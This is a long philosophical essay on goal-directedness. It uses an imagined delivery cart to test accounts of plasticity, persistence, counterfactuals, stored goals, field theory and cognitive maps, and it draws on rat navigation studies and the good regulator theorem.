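Suppose the builders are going to close either B–G or C–G for the day and will radio their choice, which is the earlier variable, to the cart. The cart turns towards C if they close B–G and towards B if they close C–G, and it reaches G in both cases. In either case, the opposite turn would lead it into a barrier. So the cart's turn is directively correlated with the state of the corridors. The definition doesn't refer to wanting to get to G, and every cause in it comes before its effect.

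Richard Braithwaite, in *Scientific Explanation* (1953), concentrated on plasticity, the ability to reach the same goal in different circumstances by alternative forms of activity. He defined a system's variancy as the set of circumstances in which it would reach the goal from a given starting state. When the cart is parked at A with G as its stored goal, corridor C–D makes no difference, and each of the other four corridors can be open or closed, which gives 16 possible situations. The route via B is open in four of them and the route via C is open in four, but the situation with all four corridors open is counted in both groups. If the map is up to date, the cart will therefore reach G in 4 + 4 − 1 = 7 situations.

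Unlike the first cart, which can arrive by different routes, a cart whose map nobody ever updates always sets off via B. It therefore arrives in only four situations, and by the same route every time. Its variancy still has several members, but only because the state of the corridors to C doesn't affect whether it arrives.

Ernest Nagel added persistence. In Tugby's formulation, a system is persistent with respect to an outcome if it responds to disturbances within a certain range with compensating changes that keep it on course. A disturbance is anything that would prevent the outcome if the system did not compensate. The worn wheel that pulls the cart to the right is a disturbance because, without the steering, the cart would eventually hit the wall.

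Nagel also adopted Sommerhoff's requirement that the variables governing the system be independent. Within limits, each could have any value at a given moment, whatever the values of the others. The cart can be 10 cm to the right of the centre line with its wheels pointing in any direction. The program connects the wheels' direction to the drift, but no law of nature does.

All these definitions describe an organised system as it is now. Tugby notes that this tradition treats the system's history and its designer's intentions as irrelevant. If a storm in a scrapyard assembled a working copy of the cart, the copy would be just as goal-directed as the original. The exclusion is deliberate, because explaining the cart's goal by its designer's intentions would explain one kind of purpose by another.

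### The marble in the bowl

Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, shows that a system can be plastic and persistent without having a goal. A marble in a bowl is plastic because it reaches the bottom from any starting point on the sides, and persistent because it rolls back whenever somebody nudges it away. The same is true of a pendulum that comes to rest after a gust of wind. But nobody thinks the marble has the goal of being at the bottom. Bedau calls the task of excluding such cases the equilibrium problem. Nagel had already admitted that plasticity and persistence apply to nearly every process that restores an equilibrium.

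The resemblance is closer than it looks. Fill a wide, shallow bowl with syrup, so that the marble cannot build up speed. It then moves at a rate proportional to the slope beneath it, and near the bottom the slope is proportional to x, the marble's distance from the centre. In any fixed interval the marble therefore covers a fixed fraction k of the distance it has left. If a steady current in the syrup also adds d to its position in each interval, then

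x_next = x − k·x + d.

This is the rule for the cart's steering. With the same k, d and starting point, the marble passes through the same positions as the cart and settles in the same place. An observer could not tell from a list of positions which of the two objects it came from, so no definition based only on such lists can include the cart's steering and exclude the marble.

### Six attempts to keep the marble out

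A natural reaction is that the marble is too simple. Bedau considers six conditions that might capture this idea, most of them interpretations of Nagel's requirement that the variables be independent.

On the most straightforward reading, at least two independent variables must govern the system. This condition excludes the marble and the simple pendulum, but it includes a pendulum whose bob hangs from a rubber band. The band's length changes with air temperature, which cannot be calculated from the force of gravity. The condition also includes a pendulum hanging from a balloon, because changes in air pressure move the balloon up and down and so slightly vary the pull of gravity. Neither has a goal if a simple pendulum has none. Bedau adds that most actual pendulums would meet the condition, because air resistance and similar factors vary independently of gravity.

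In both these examples, only gravity brings the bob back, so the condition could require at least two independent restoring forces. Bedau's model of a genuine case is the system that keeps the concentration of water in a mammal's blood at about 90 per cent. In his simplified version, there are two restoring processes: the kidneys take water out of the blood and the muscles release water into it. But a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath also has two restoring forces, gravity and magnetism, and adding the magnet surely does not give the pendulum a goal.

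Requiring the two restoring processes to be coordinated as well would exclude the magnetic pendulum, but it would also exclude the kidneys and muscles. The kidneys and muscles each respond directly only to the concentration of water in the blood and don't adjust to each other, just as gravity and magnetism respond separately to the same deviation of the bob.

The fourth condition requires the restoring forces to be independent of the forces that push the system off course. Pendulums fail this test because the position of the bob fixes the force that brings it back, but the cart fails it too. Once the cart has settled, its correction always equals the pull of the worn wheel. Persistence consists in this matching, so a system whose corrections were independent of the disturbances would not be steering.

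Nagel's own revision was to ignore any matching that the system itself brings about. His example was a Watt governor disconnected from its engine. The engine can then run at any speed, whatever the spread of the governor's arms, so no law of nature connects speed and spread. The two match only when somebody has connected the governor to the engine. Bedau replies that the same is true of the marble. If the bowl shatters, the marble no longer returns when pushed, so its return also depends on how somebody put the parts together.

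This reply is less convincing than his others. An unhitched governor still has a spread, and an engineer can set it to different values whatever the engine's speed. When the bowl is in pieces, nothing pushes the marble back, so there is no restoring force whose independence we could test. Bedau might answer with a bowl made of a flexible sheet, which someone could bend to give any slope at any point. But while the bowl has a definite shape, the marble's position directly fixes the slope under it, whereas in the steam engine the connection runs through a separate part that an engineer can remove.

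The last condition, which Bedau takes from the philosopher Robert Van Gulick, is that the causal connection between disturbance and correction must not be simple and direct. Bedau's counterexample is a pendulum whose steel bob hangs from a balloon by a rubber band and swings above an electromagnet. The whole apparatus hangs from the bob of another pendulum, in a chamber without gravity. A generator at a distant waterfall powers the magnet, and the temperature of the rubber band depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge. These connections are complex and indirect, but the pendulum still has no goal. Bedau concludes that complexity does not supply what the earlier conditions lacked, and proposes that the behaviour has to be of some value to something.

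### Four replies for a defender

One way out is to give up the word "intrinsically" and keep "may be interpreted". A plastic and persistent system would then be goal-directed only relative to somebody's interest in the state it maintains. Bedau has good objections to this. Nothing would have had goals before there were people. The view also gives the wrong answer about undiscovered animals, which presumably pursue their food although nobody cares whether they get it. And somebody may care whether a marble returns to the bottom of a bowl without giving the marble and bowl a goal.

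A second option is to accept that the marble is goal-directed. Nagel thought this would make the concept useless, since it would apply to nearly everything. But "warm" is a useful word even though everything has a temperature, and goal-directedness might also come in degrees. The marble would then be very slightly goal-directed, the cart somewhat more, and a falcon much more.

Degrees of goal-directedness are hard to measure. Counting starting points would rank the marble above the cart, because the marble can reach the bottom of the bowl from infinitely many places on its side, while the cart has only seven situations. Counting different routes looks more promising. James's frog gets round the rim of its jar, and the cart goes via C when B–G is closed, but a marble behind a ridge in the bowl stays there. However, water behind a dam rises until it flows over or around it, and few people think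 that rivers have goals. By this measure, the cart's steering would score much closer to the marble than to the cart's own route planning. Treating goal-directedness as a matter of degree would make the equilibrium problem less alarming, but the theory is still an outline because it lacks a unit of measurement.

A third reply, already available in 1943, concerns the source of the energy. Rosenblueth and colleagues considered only active behaviour as a candidate for purpose, and the marble's behaviour is passive because the person who pushes it up the side of the bowl supplies the energy for its roll back down. The cart has to draw on its battery to return to the centre line, and an animal on its food. Bedau's statement of the problem omits this requirement.

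However, having its own energy supply is neither sufficient nor necessary for a system to be goal-directed. A star burns its own fuel and keeps its core at a fairly steady temperature, because a core that overheats expands and cools, which slows the fusion down. This behaviour is active and restores an equilibrium, but it is no more goal-directed than the marble's. Rosenblueth and colleagues classified a bird's soaring flight as passive, because the bird controls energy that remains outside it, yet a vulture that soars in search of a carcass is surely pursuing a goal.

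The remaining reply is to require a separate sensor as well. The deviation must act on one part of the system, and the state of that part must control the use of energy that does not come from the disturbance. The energy may come from a battery or a rising current of air, so the vulture qualifies. The cart, the thermostat and the Watt governor also qualify, as does the regulation of blood concentration in mammals, which have cells that respond to it. The marble has no sensor, and neither does the star, because its hot core is itself the thing that expands. The monstrous pendulum also fails because, although its electromagnet has plenty of power, nothing in the apparatus measures the bob's position.

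If Bedau added a light beam that detects when the bob strays and strengthens the magnet to bring it back, the pendulum would be a servomechanism. His argument depends on each addition leaving us as sure as before that the pendulum has no goal, and after this one many people would no longer be sure.

An observer can also detect from outside whether a system meets the requirement. A panel leaning against the wall gives the cart a wrong reading of its position, and a cover over its sensors stops it from steering, just as a strip of cardboard over the bar defeated Powers's subject. No panel or cover will have a similar effect on the marble, because it takes no reading of its position. So the cart's behaviour includes more than the positions it shares with the marble in syrup, and the behaviouristic method can still distinguish the two if the investigator interferes with the right things.

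Bedau says in a note that conclusions like the ones he draws about behaviour also apply to accounts based on internal structure, such as feedback loops. The fantail might support him. *The Engineering of Purpose* mentions that this small set of sails kept eighteenth-century windmills facing the wind. When the wind shifts, it strikes the fantail from the side, and the fantail turns the mill. The same part detects the shift and supplies the power to correct it, so the fantail fails the requirement that separate parts do these jobs, although most engineers would count it as a feedback device. It is a weather vane with gears, and perhaps we should be equally doubtful that either is goal-directed.

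Natural accidents are harder to deal with. Imagine a hillside spring that flows through a crack lined with clay. When the flow increases, the clay absorbs water and swells, which narrows the crack and reduces the flow. The state of the clay varies with the flow and controls it, while the energy comes from the weight of the water further up the hill. If the clay is a sensor, the spring is goal-directed. If it is not, the likely reason is that the clay is not there *for* measuring anything. But then the definition of a sensor relies on the notion of a function, and the defender has explained goals by using another kind of purpose. A defender who wants to avoid this should accept that the spring is goal-directed. That is easier to accept than the same conclusion about the marble, because cases like the spring are rare and share an unusual organisation with thermostats.

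### What is left of premise 2

If "goal-directed" means only "plastic and persistent", premise 2 is true but nearly uninformative. The cart and an animal would share the property with a marble, and the people who were puzzled by Romeo's behaviour were not puzzled by a marble's. The premise is more informative if "goal-directed" also requires a separate sensor and a supply of energy. The cart then shares with a falcon a kind of organisation that most equilibrium systems lack, and an engineer can describe it without mentioning wants or future causes. This part of what Rosenblueth and colleagues claimed seems to survive, but it is a claim about internal workings, which they had hoped to leave out.

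The case for the words "the same sense" in premise 2 is weaker. An animal and the cart can share an organisation even if there is more to the animal's having a goal than that organisation. If Nahas is right that goals need an agent, or Bedau that they need something for which the behaviour is good, then a falcon meets a further condition, which the cart meets at best on behalf of the people who want their parcels. The definitions also work best for goals that a system regularly reaches or at least approaches, but carts and people can set out for places they will never reach.

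## The stored goal, and goals that are never reached

Suppose builders demolish room G and nobody updates the cart's map. When an operator sets G as the goal, the cart still drives towards B. The cart's variancy, in Braithwaite's sense, used to have seven members and now has none, because no route ends at G any more. If having a goal is a pattern of reaching it, the cart does not have the goal of getting to G, even though it is hard to describe its behaviour in any other way.

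According to Tugby, the philosopher Lowell Nissen called accounts like Braithwaite's "trial and success" theories, because they let us attribute a goal to a system only after we have seen similar systems reach it. Yet plenty of goal-directed behaviour never reaches its goal. A missile may chase a decoy, and chemists may spend years looking for an element that does not exist. With a gain of 2.5, the cart swings further and further from the centre line, although every steering correction is towards it. Goals that do not exist are especially awkward for Rosenblueth and colleagues, who suggested that all purposeful behaviour may need a signal from the goal at some time, because a nonexistent element cannot send one. Tugby reports that Richard Taylor raised this problem in 1950.

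### The cat at the empty mousehole

If a defender stops requiring success, an animal's behaviour no longer settles which goal it has, as Israel Scheffler showed in *The Anatomy of Inquiry* (1963). A cat crouches in front of a mousehole, and nothing comes out. We naturally suppose that it is trying to catch a mouse, but its crouching fits any number of other goals equally well, such as catching a bird or getting a bowl of cream. If the cat had caught a mouse, we could identify its goal from that success.

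Tugby gives the example of his baby son crying at night while both parents sleep through it. The goal of the crying could have been milk, play or a cuddle, and there ought to be a right answer even if the parents don't know it. But if a goal is only a pattern in behaviour, and the crying is the same in all three cases, nothing makes one answer right.

The same can happen with the cart. If its battery dies halfway to C, it will have made the same journey whether its goal was D, or G with B–G marked closed.

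The cyberneticists hoped to explain purpose without assuming intentions, so it doesn't help them to say that the cat intends to catch a mouse or that the operator intends the cart to go to D, though both may be true.

### If a mouse had appeared

A better repair considers what the cat would have done. On this proposal, the cat's crouching has the goal of catching a mouse if and only if the cat would have caught a mouse had one appeared, and would have persisted by chasing it had it run away. Statements about what would have happened in other circumstances are called counterfactuals. They distinguish the two journeys that end with a dead battery, because with a fresh battery one would have continued to D and the other to G.

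Tugby argues that this repair runs into the same trouble as later attempts to define dispositions, such as being fragile or soluble, by counterfactuals. On a simple definition of this kind, a wire is live if current would flow from it when a conductor touched it. C. B. Martin imagined a live wire connected to a machine that would cut the power at the instant of contact, so that no current would flow even though the wire is live beforehand.

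In Tugby's version with the cat, its owner would produce some salmon just as the mouse appeared. The cat would lose interest and never catch the mouse, yet until then it was crouching there to catch one. Nissen described similar cases in 1981, more than a decade before Martin's machine. For example, someone may have the goal of unlocking a door but be ready to give up if the lock looks intimidating.

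David Lewis's answer for dispositions was to require that the thing keep the relevant internal properties for long enough. The cat would then have to catch the mouse in cases where it keeps certain psychological and physical properties after the mouse appears. The obvious candidate for these properties is whatever makes the cat want a mouse and not salmon. So the repaired definition already relies on a state inside the cat that determines its goal.

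In other cases, something outside the animal prevents it from reaching its goal without changing the animal internally. Similarly, a large enough pile of uranium is disposed to undergo a chain reaction, but boron rods can prevent the reaction by absorbing the radiation, without changing the uranium itself. Douglas Ehring described a bird of prey that systematically misses, wounding its prey without killing it. Tugby suggests that the prey might cast unusual shadows that disorientate the bird. The bird keeps trying to kill, but it would not succeed however often prey appeared.

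The same bird also shows that an animal can behave as if it had a goal that it does not have. It reliably and persistently wounds its prey, so the counterfactual definition implies that wounding is its goal. Lewis's comparable example is a styrofoam dish that is not fragile but, when struck, makes a noise that would provoke a bystander into tearing it apart. Scheffler's bowl of cream is a similar case. If somebody put the bowl within the crouching cat's reach, the cat would drink the cream, so the definition implies that cream is also a goal of its crouching.

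The cream example is less convincing than the bird example, because a defender can choose a better counterfactual. The cat would leave if it learned that the hole was empty, but it would stay if it learned that there was no cream in the house. This connects the crouching with mice. However, the new counterfactual brings in belief because it is about what the cat learns, and premise 2 of the no-mystery argument was supposed to be true whether or not the cart believes anything.

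### Unless something prevents it

All these cases involve some sort of interference, so one could add that the cat would catch the mouse unless something prevented it. Andrew Woodfield considered a clause like this in 1976 on Braithwaite's behalf. The clause is imprecise unless it specifies what counts as an obstacle. A list would have to include salmon, shadows, floods and heart attacks, and it would never end. But if an obstacle is anything that stops the outcome, the clause is empty. Even a bicycle leaning against a wall in Leeds would then get to Rome unless something prevented it, because the lack of a rider would count as an obstacle.

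Tugby shows how a less obvious version of the clause becomes circular. Another of Scheffler's animals is a dog trapped in a cave, pawing at the door. Suppose that if the door opened, the dog would feel the bitter cold and decide to stay inside. We could say that the dog would leave provided that its goal did not change, but that uses the word we are trying to define. We could say instead that the dog would leave in ideal conditions, but we can tell that frost is not ideal only if we already know that the dog wants to get out.

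Tugby does not claim to have proved that every counterfactual definition must fail. He also asks what makes such counterfactuals true, since something about the dog as it is now ought to explain what it would do if the door opened. He answers that goal-directedness is an irreducible property. In the cart, at least, something more ordinary could make the counterfactuals true.

### The letter in the memory

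Frederick Adams, in a 1979 paper on functions, and Roger Faber, in *Clockwork Garden* (1986), proposed that a goal-directed system contains a representation of its goal. In Adams's example, the position of a thermostat's dial represents the goal. The feedback then need not come from the target, because the system has its own representation of the target. A thermostat set to 25 °C in a house with a broken boiler still has a goal of 25 °C, even if the house never reaches it.

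*The Role of Intention in Intentional Action* (Adams and Mele, 1987) applies a theory with cybernetic roots to people. On its control model, perception, rather than the intention itself, supplies information about how a movement is going. Similarly, a thermostat's dial sets the target temperature while its thermometer measures the actual one.

Suppose the cart's program lets it mark a corridor as closed when it meets a barrier. On the morning after the demolition, it drives 10 metres to B and another 10 towards G, where it finds rubble. It marks B–G closed, plans again, and drives back through B and A to C and then along C–G, another 10 + 10 + 15 + 15 = 50 metres. There it meets the other side of the rubble, marks C–G closed, finds no route left and stops. Its behaviour is plastic and persistent over these 70 metres, although the room it is heading for no longer exists.

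At every stage, the letter G in the cart's memory helped cause what it did next. If the memory had held D instead, the cart would have driven 20 metres through C and never gone near the rubble. Animals can also search for food that is no longer there, so the cart now resembles them in a way that the purely behavioural definitions left out.

The stored letter also identifies the goal in the cases that caused trouble for the counterfactuals. If the operator would have cancelled the order as soon as the cart reached B, its goal was still G until then. If a porter always blocks the door of G, the letter is still G. If a faulty distance counter makes the cart always stop at the linen cupboard just before G, it behaves like a cart that delivers to linen cupboards, but its stored goal is G. The cart whose battery died on the way to C was going wherever its memory specified, and an engineer could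 find out where by examining the dead machine.

### Changing one state

To find out, the engineer needs a way to tell a stored goal from everything else in the machine. One test is to change a single internal state, leave the rest unchanged, and see whether the target of the behaviour changes. Suppose the cart is at A with all the corridors open and G as its stored goal.

| The engineer's change | The cart's behaviour | Has the target changed? |
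| --- | --- | --- |
| Marks B–G closed on the map | Goes to G via C | No |
| Raises the steering gain from 0.5 to 1.5 | Swings from side to side on its way to G | No |
| Disconnects the battery | Stays at A | No |
| Replaces the letter G with D | Goes to D via C | Yes |

A single trip is not enough, because the cart turns towards C in both the first row and the last. The engineer should also close A–C and check whether the cart now takes the long way to D, through B and G. If it does, changing the letter has changed the outcome the cart compensates for, not just one of its turns.

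The change must also reach the copy the program is using. If the cart copies the letter into its route planner at the start of each trip, changing the original when the cart is halfway to B will have no effect until the next trip. A negative result may therefore mean only that the engineer changed the wrong copy.

Powers's test identifies which quantity a system controls by disturbing the system's surroundings. This test identifies which internal state sets the target. It is not enough to show whether a system is goal-directed, because bending the marble's bowl also changes where the marble comes to rest. But the bowl's shape also pushes the marble back, whereas the letter in the cart's memory doesn't push the cart. A Watt governor is somewhere in between, because altering its linkage changes the speed at which the engine settles but usually also changes how strongly the valve responds. A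 thermostat's dial is a better example of a stored goal, because someone can turn it without changing the rest of the loop.

### Can a dial represent anything?

Ehring, Nissen and Woodfield all criticised the idea that simple devices contain representations of their goals. Tugby agrees that it is hard to see how a thermostat could literally represent anything. A representation can be about something that does not exist, so it seems to require intentionality, which many philosophers regard as the mark of a mind. Woodfield thought that such devices could represent goals only in a metaphorical sense borrowed from minds. If so, representation cannot explain what gives the thermostat its goal. And if intentionality is itself a purposive notion, Adams and Faber have again explained one kind of purpose by another.

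The objection is partly right. The numerals on the dial represent temperatures to the people who read them, and the thermostat would still keep the room at 25 °C if somebody scraped them off. But the dial controls the temperature through its place in the comparator, where its setting determines which reading reduces the error to zero. We can describe that role entirely in terms of causes, since subtracting one voltage from another does not require a purpose. A defender can therefore give up the word "represents" and claim only that a present state of the device determines the outcome it steers towards.

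The reply even covers goals that nothing could reach. A freezer might have a dial that goes down to −400 °C and a motor that is either fully on or off. Settings of −300 and −400 are both below absolute zero, so the motor would run without stopping at either one, whatever the actual temperature. But an engineer could take out the comparator, feed it artificial readings, and find that its output changes sign at −300 in one case and at −400 in the other. Tugby admits that it is not entirely clear whether his own theory can handle impossible goals.

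Tugby could object that this bench test also relies on counterfactuals, and that someone might build a comparator that breaks whenever the critical reading arrives. That is true, but this is Martin's problem about live wires, which also applies to fragile glasses and soluble tablets. If it is the only difficulty left, goals are no more mysterious than fragility. Tugby might not regard that as a defeat, because he thinks powers such as fragility are themselves directed at ends.

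The comparator makes the goal definite, but it leaves open what gives the goal its content. In the thermostat, it fixes a reading, which a candle under the sensor can produce without warming the room. In the cart, it fixes a letter, and nothing in the route program connects that letter with a room that builders put up and later knocked down. Something other than the comparator has to give the goal the content *room G*.

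### Goals without storage

A bacterium can swim towards food without a stored goal. *E. coli*, for instance, swims in short runs separated by random tumbles, and it tumbles less often if the concentration of food has been rising over the last few seconds. On average this takes it towards higher concentrations, although nothing inside it records where the food is.

Daniel McShea, a biologist at Duke University, and his colleague Gunnar Babcock take such cases as their model for all goal-directedness. *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology* (McShea and Babcock, 2024) describes a goal-directed thing as a small thing inside a large field that directs it. The gradient surrounds the bacterium, the sound of a ship surrounds a homing torpedo, and sunlight surrounds a sunflower. Because the field is present wherever the thing wanders, it can correct the thing's mistakes, which explains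 persistence. The thing can also start from anywhere in the field, which explains plasticity. On his web page about teleology, McShea applies this to the old puzzle about causes that come after their effects, and concludes that no future state has to direct the bacterium, because the large field that directs it is already there.

The theory allows for goal-directed things that never reach their goals. Babcock and McShea (2022) regard it as a hallmark of such things that nothing predetermines them to succeed. A bacterium that dies halfway up the gradient, for example, was still behaving in a goal-directed way.

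The theory also treats the marble in the bowl as goal-directed within a gravitational field, but only to a very low degree. Earlier talk of degrees lacked a measure, which McShea and Babcock provide. They count how many levels of fields and contained things are nested in a system, and how many such hierarchies operate side by side. The marble has one level, while a dung beetle, which uses the Milky Way to roll its ball away from the dung pile in a straight line, has many. The measure is still rough because it depends on recognizing what is a field. The John Templeton Foundation's grant description *purpose agency and field theory* says that more work is needed on what counts as a directing field and on how fields direct things.

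McShea and Babcock's best evidence comes from embryos. The cells of an early fruit fly embryo carry the same genes, yet some contribute to the head and others to the far end of the body. A record that is the same in every cell cannot explain this difference, but chemical gradients across the embryo can, because each cell responds to the concentration at its location. The gradients are outside the cells but inside the embryo, so McShea and Babcock insist that "internal" and "external" mean nothing until we say what they are relative to.

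*Field goals*, a conference abstract on the theory, gives the example of satellite signals guiding an autonomous car to its waypoint. But two cars side by side receive the same signals and may drive to different towns. The signals help each car work out where it is, but the cars' destinations differ because of what is stored in each one. Similarly, in a single oxygen gradient, bacteria that need oxygen swim up and bacteria that oxygen poisons swim down. Their direction depends on both the gradient and something in the cell that makes more oxygen, or less, count as an improvement.

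So a goal-directed system does not need to store a place, but it does need an internal state that determines how it uses the field. We can see the difference by comparing the cart with a second one that has no map and steers towards a radio beacon in room G.

| Change | Cart with a map | Cart with a receiver |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Staff move room G and its beacon to another wing | Goes to the old place | Goes to the new place |
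| A power cut silences the beacon | Goes to G | Loses its way |
| An engineer replaces the letter G with D | Goes to D | Has no letter to replace |

Field theory better explains the behaviour of the second cart, bacteria, sunflowers and embryonic cells. It also explains the first cart's steering quite well, since the walls extend along the whole corridor and correct the cart wherever it drifts. It explains the errand to a demolished room poorly, because a room that no longer exists produces no field. An account based on stored goals easily explains that errand, as well as explorers who set out for imaginary cities, but it explains little about how a cell finds its place in an embryo. Neither account alone can explain why a torpedo that hits a noisy decoy has missed, because the sound field led to the decoy and the torpedo's comparator had the reading it was set to reach.

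Babcock and McShea (2021), in *An externalist teleology*, prefer fields because they want to explain every goal by external physical causes. They trace the long tradition of explaining growth and behaviour by inner natures back to Aristotle, and think it led to vital forces. They name genes and intentions as the hard cases for their own approach. But a letter stored in a chip is internal without being mysterious in the way vital forces are, because anyone can see how it got there and what it does.

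### Machines that want

McShea and Babcock extend the theory to desires. Someone going to post a letter may stop to talk to a neighbour or avoid a dog, and still reach the post office. They suggest that the desire to post the letter is some kind of field in the brain, perhaps of neural activity, which surrounds the mechanisms for thought and movement and keeps bringing them back to the errand. They call this idea speculative and say it lacks positive evidence. In *Agency as Internal Control*, Babcock and McShea (2024) connect an agent's degree of agency with the number and depth of the fields inside it.

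If they are right, the way a machine is built matters. McShea (2013) argued in *Machine wanting* that a machine running on pure logic will never want anything, because a want is a physical thing or event and no chain of reasoning can have one as its conclusion. On his web page he imagines a purely logical being that sees a bear charging. It deduces that the bear will knock it down and eat it, but does nothing because it does not care. To build a machine that wants, engineers would have to put the mechanism that produces its behaviour inside a directing field. McShea thought a computer might simulate this containment, but physical containment seemed to him to work better, so new hardware may be necessary. In 2024 he and Babcock wrote that in the brain the containment would have to be literal and physical.

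The argument about logic is sound but limited. Nobody can deduce from the lengths of the corridors that the cart should go to G. But the cart does not deduce its goal. The operator stores the letter as an electric charge in a chip, and the route program plans from it. A want could therefore be a stored state from which planning starts, even though it cannot be the conclusion of an argument.

McShea could reply that the letter gives the cart a destination but no urge to get there. That may be true if wanting involves feeling something. But he introduced fields to explain persistence and plasticity, and the cart turned back from the rubble and tried the other corridor using only an ordinary chip, with no field around its route program.

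## The stored map

The route program needed both the letter G and its list of corridors to send the cart back from the rubble to try the other corridor. A list of letters and numbers looks nothing like a building, so something other than resemblance must make it a map.

A structure inside a system is a map of the surroundings if its parts correspond to parts of the surroundings, the relations between them match, and the system uses this match to choose its actions. In the cart's memory, each letter corresponds to a junction, each entry to a corridor, and a larger number to a longer corridor. If one route adds up to less than another in the memory, it is also shorter in the building. The memory leaves out the doors, the paint and the stairs, but a match can omit detail and still preserve the relations that matter. Mathematicians call this kind of match a homomorphism.

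The second condition is needed because matches are common. Tonneau (2011), in *Metaphor and Truth*, quotes the philosopher William Ramsey's example of driftwood on an empty beach that happens to lie in a pattern tracing the way to a nearby lake. The driftwood represents nothing until somebody uses it to find the lake.

The same condition determines what a map represents. The list in the cart's memory represents the building's corridors because the cart finds short routes through the building by using a list that matches them. The list would match a bus network equally well if five services happened to connect five villages in the same pattern as the corridors and take 10, 10, 15, 15 and 5 minutes, but the cart doesn't use the list to travel between villages. As Tonneau reports, Ramsey likewise holds that a structure in a rat's brain represents a maze, whatever else it may match, because the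 maze is what the rat is finding its way through.

### A detour before any error

Suppose the cart is standing at A, in the middle of the corridor, when a porter radios that B–G is shut. Its steering error is zero, and its sensors cannot detect a barrier beyond B. The program marks B–G closed, and the cart takes the 30-metre route through C. A cart that learns of barriers only by meeting them would drive 10 metres to B, return to A, and then drive the same 30 metres, for a total of 50 metres.

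Feedback corrects a gap after a sensor has registered it. The cart with the map changed course before anything went wrong, and the cause was a radio message it had already received, not a future event. A thermostat could receive the same message and do nothing with it. The message about corridor B–G affects a trip from A only if something in the machine links that corridor to the route to G.

An engineer could get the same behaviour without a map by using a table that lists which corridor to take next. The table would need an entry for each combination of the 5 places where the cart might be, the 4 other places it might be going, and the 2⁵ patterns of open and closed corridors. That is 5 × 4 × 32 = 640 entries, and no single entry corresponds to a corridor. If building work stretched A–B from 10 metres to 25, the cart with the map would need one new number. The route A–B–G would then total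 35 metres, so the cart would go to G through C. For the cart with the table, somebody would have to check the entries for every trip that might use A–B.

Kenneth Craik, a Cambridge psychologist, described the advantage in general terms in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943). An organism that carries a "small-scale model" of outside reality and of its own possible actions can try out alternatives, pick the best, and react to situations before they arise. Craik used "model" to mean a physical system whose relations have the same structure as those of the process it imitates. His example was Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that looks nothing like the sea but works the same way in essential respects. He thought nervous systems do something similar, though he had little direct evidence.

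### Do rats have maps?

The best-known evidence came from Edward Tolman, a psychologist at Berkeley who introduced the term "cognitive map" in 1948. In 1930 he and Charles Honzik ran hungry rats through a maze of 14 T-shaped units once a day for 17 days. One group found food at the end every day, and another never did. A third group found none until the eleventh day, and before then it made nearly as many wrong turns as the group that never found food. After a single meal in the maze, the third group's errors dropped to about the level of the group fed there from the start.

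Tolman called this latent learning. It suggests that a rat can store information before it has a use for it, as the cart holds a list of corridors before anyone orders a delivery. But the rats might have stored only the correct turn at each junction, which is closer to the table than to the map. They may also have been rewarded without food, since being lifted out of the maze may be something a rat wants. Many laboratories repeated the experiment over the next twenty years, and a substantial minority failed to find the effect.

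Tolman and Honzik's detour experiment bears more directly on maps. A straight path, a medium loop and a long loop led to food, and the medium loop rejoined the straight path before the end. When a barrier closed the straight path near the start, the rats usually took the medium loop. The experimenters then moved the barrier to the final stretch, which the straight path and the medium loop shared. Most rats on the open, elevated track backed away from it and took the long loop without trying the medium one. They behaved as if they knew that the barrier they had met on the straight path also closed the medium loop. Results in later experiments varied, and rats tended to do worse in walled alleys, where they could not see across the maze.

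In 1946 Tolman and two colleagues tested whether rats could take short cuts. They taught rats a roundabout path to food, then closed it and offered 18 new paths that fanned out. About 36 per cent of the rats chose the path that led nearest to the food, compared with about 6 per cent expected by chance. But a lamp had been shining near the food throughout, so the rats may simply have headed for the light. Attempts to repeat the result in the late 1940s mostly failed, and in 2013 Roddy Grieves and Paul Dudchenko found that their rats would take a short cut they had used before but not a new one. The behavioural evidence for maps in rats is therefore uneven, and the evidence from detours is the strongest.

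A second line of evidence came from cells in the rat's hippocampus, now called place cells. O'Keefe (1994), in *Cognitive Maps, Time and Causality*, describes how these cells are active when the animal goes to one particular location and not elsewhere. Cells in a neighbouring region signal which way the animal is facing, and information about its speed also reaches the hippocampus. O'Keefe argued that places, directions and distances give the brain the ingredients of a map. He suggested that the brain might use the geometrical centre of the surrounding landmarks as an origin and measure directions from the axis along which they are most spread out. A rat 2 metres east and 1 metre north of the centre, with food 5 metres east and 5 metres north of it, could subtract its own position from the food's and find that the food is 3 metres east and 4 metres north of where it stands, or 5 metres away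 in a straight line.

O'Keefe distinguished using a map from two simpler ways of getting about. An animal can head for a landmark by moving so that its image grows, much as the cart with a receiver heads for its beacon, or it can learn to make a particular turn at a particular corner. Damage to the hippocampus separates these abilities. Rats with this damage have no trouble swimming to a platform they can see, but they cannot learn to find one hidden below the surface. O'Keefe also held that rats build their maps out of curiosity rather than to meet an immediate need, which would explain latent learning.

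Guest and Martin, in *Are Neurocognitive Representations ‘Small Cakes’?*, doubt that any of this explains how animals navigate. They regard a place cell as a correlation between a recording and a variable the experimenter chose, the animal's location, and they think this correlation needs explaining and is not itself an explanation. If a scientist adds that the cells represent places to the animal, someone has to read the representation. A reader inside the head would need its own mind and maps, those maps would need another reader, and so on without end. Guest and Martin also quote Edwin Guthrie's 1935 complaint that charts do not control the movements of a ship.

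The regress is a real danger, but the cart avoids it because its reader is a short program that adds up lengths and picks the smallest total, which requires no map of the map. Guthrie was right that a map can't guide behaviour unless it is connected to movement, and the question about the hippocampus is whether anybody has found that connection. The damage experiments show that the region matters, but not how its cells steer the animal. In 2020, researchers at University College London tested this more precisely by activating a small number of place cells in mice that were moving through a virtual corridor. They chose cells for locations that mattered to the task, and the stimulation shifted the animals' behaviour in it. This shows that the cells influence behaviour as well as correlating with places. How the rest of the brain turns their activity into a route is still largely unknown, and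 on that point Guest and Martin's complaint stands.

### Must a good regulator be a model?

Some theorists have tried to prove that anything that controls its surroundings well must contain a model of them. If they were right, we could tell from a rat's behaviour alone that it has such a model. The most famous attempt is by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, who claimed in the title of a 1970 paper that "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system".

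In this set-up, a regulator observes a system's state and responds, and the state and response together determine the outcome. A regulator is good if its outcomes vary as little as possible. Conant and Ashby measured variation by entropy, which is zero when the outcome is always the same and higher when outcomes are harder to predict. For example, half the floors in the building might slope left and half right. The cart has one steering setting for each slope, and the wrong setting sends it into the wall. If it always uses the correct setting, it stays in the corridor and the entropy is 0. If it tosses a coin on left slopes only, it hits the wall on a quarter of all floors, and the entropy is 0.81 bits.

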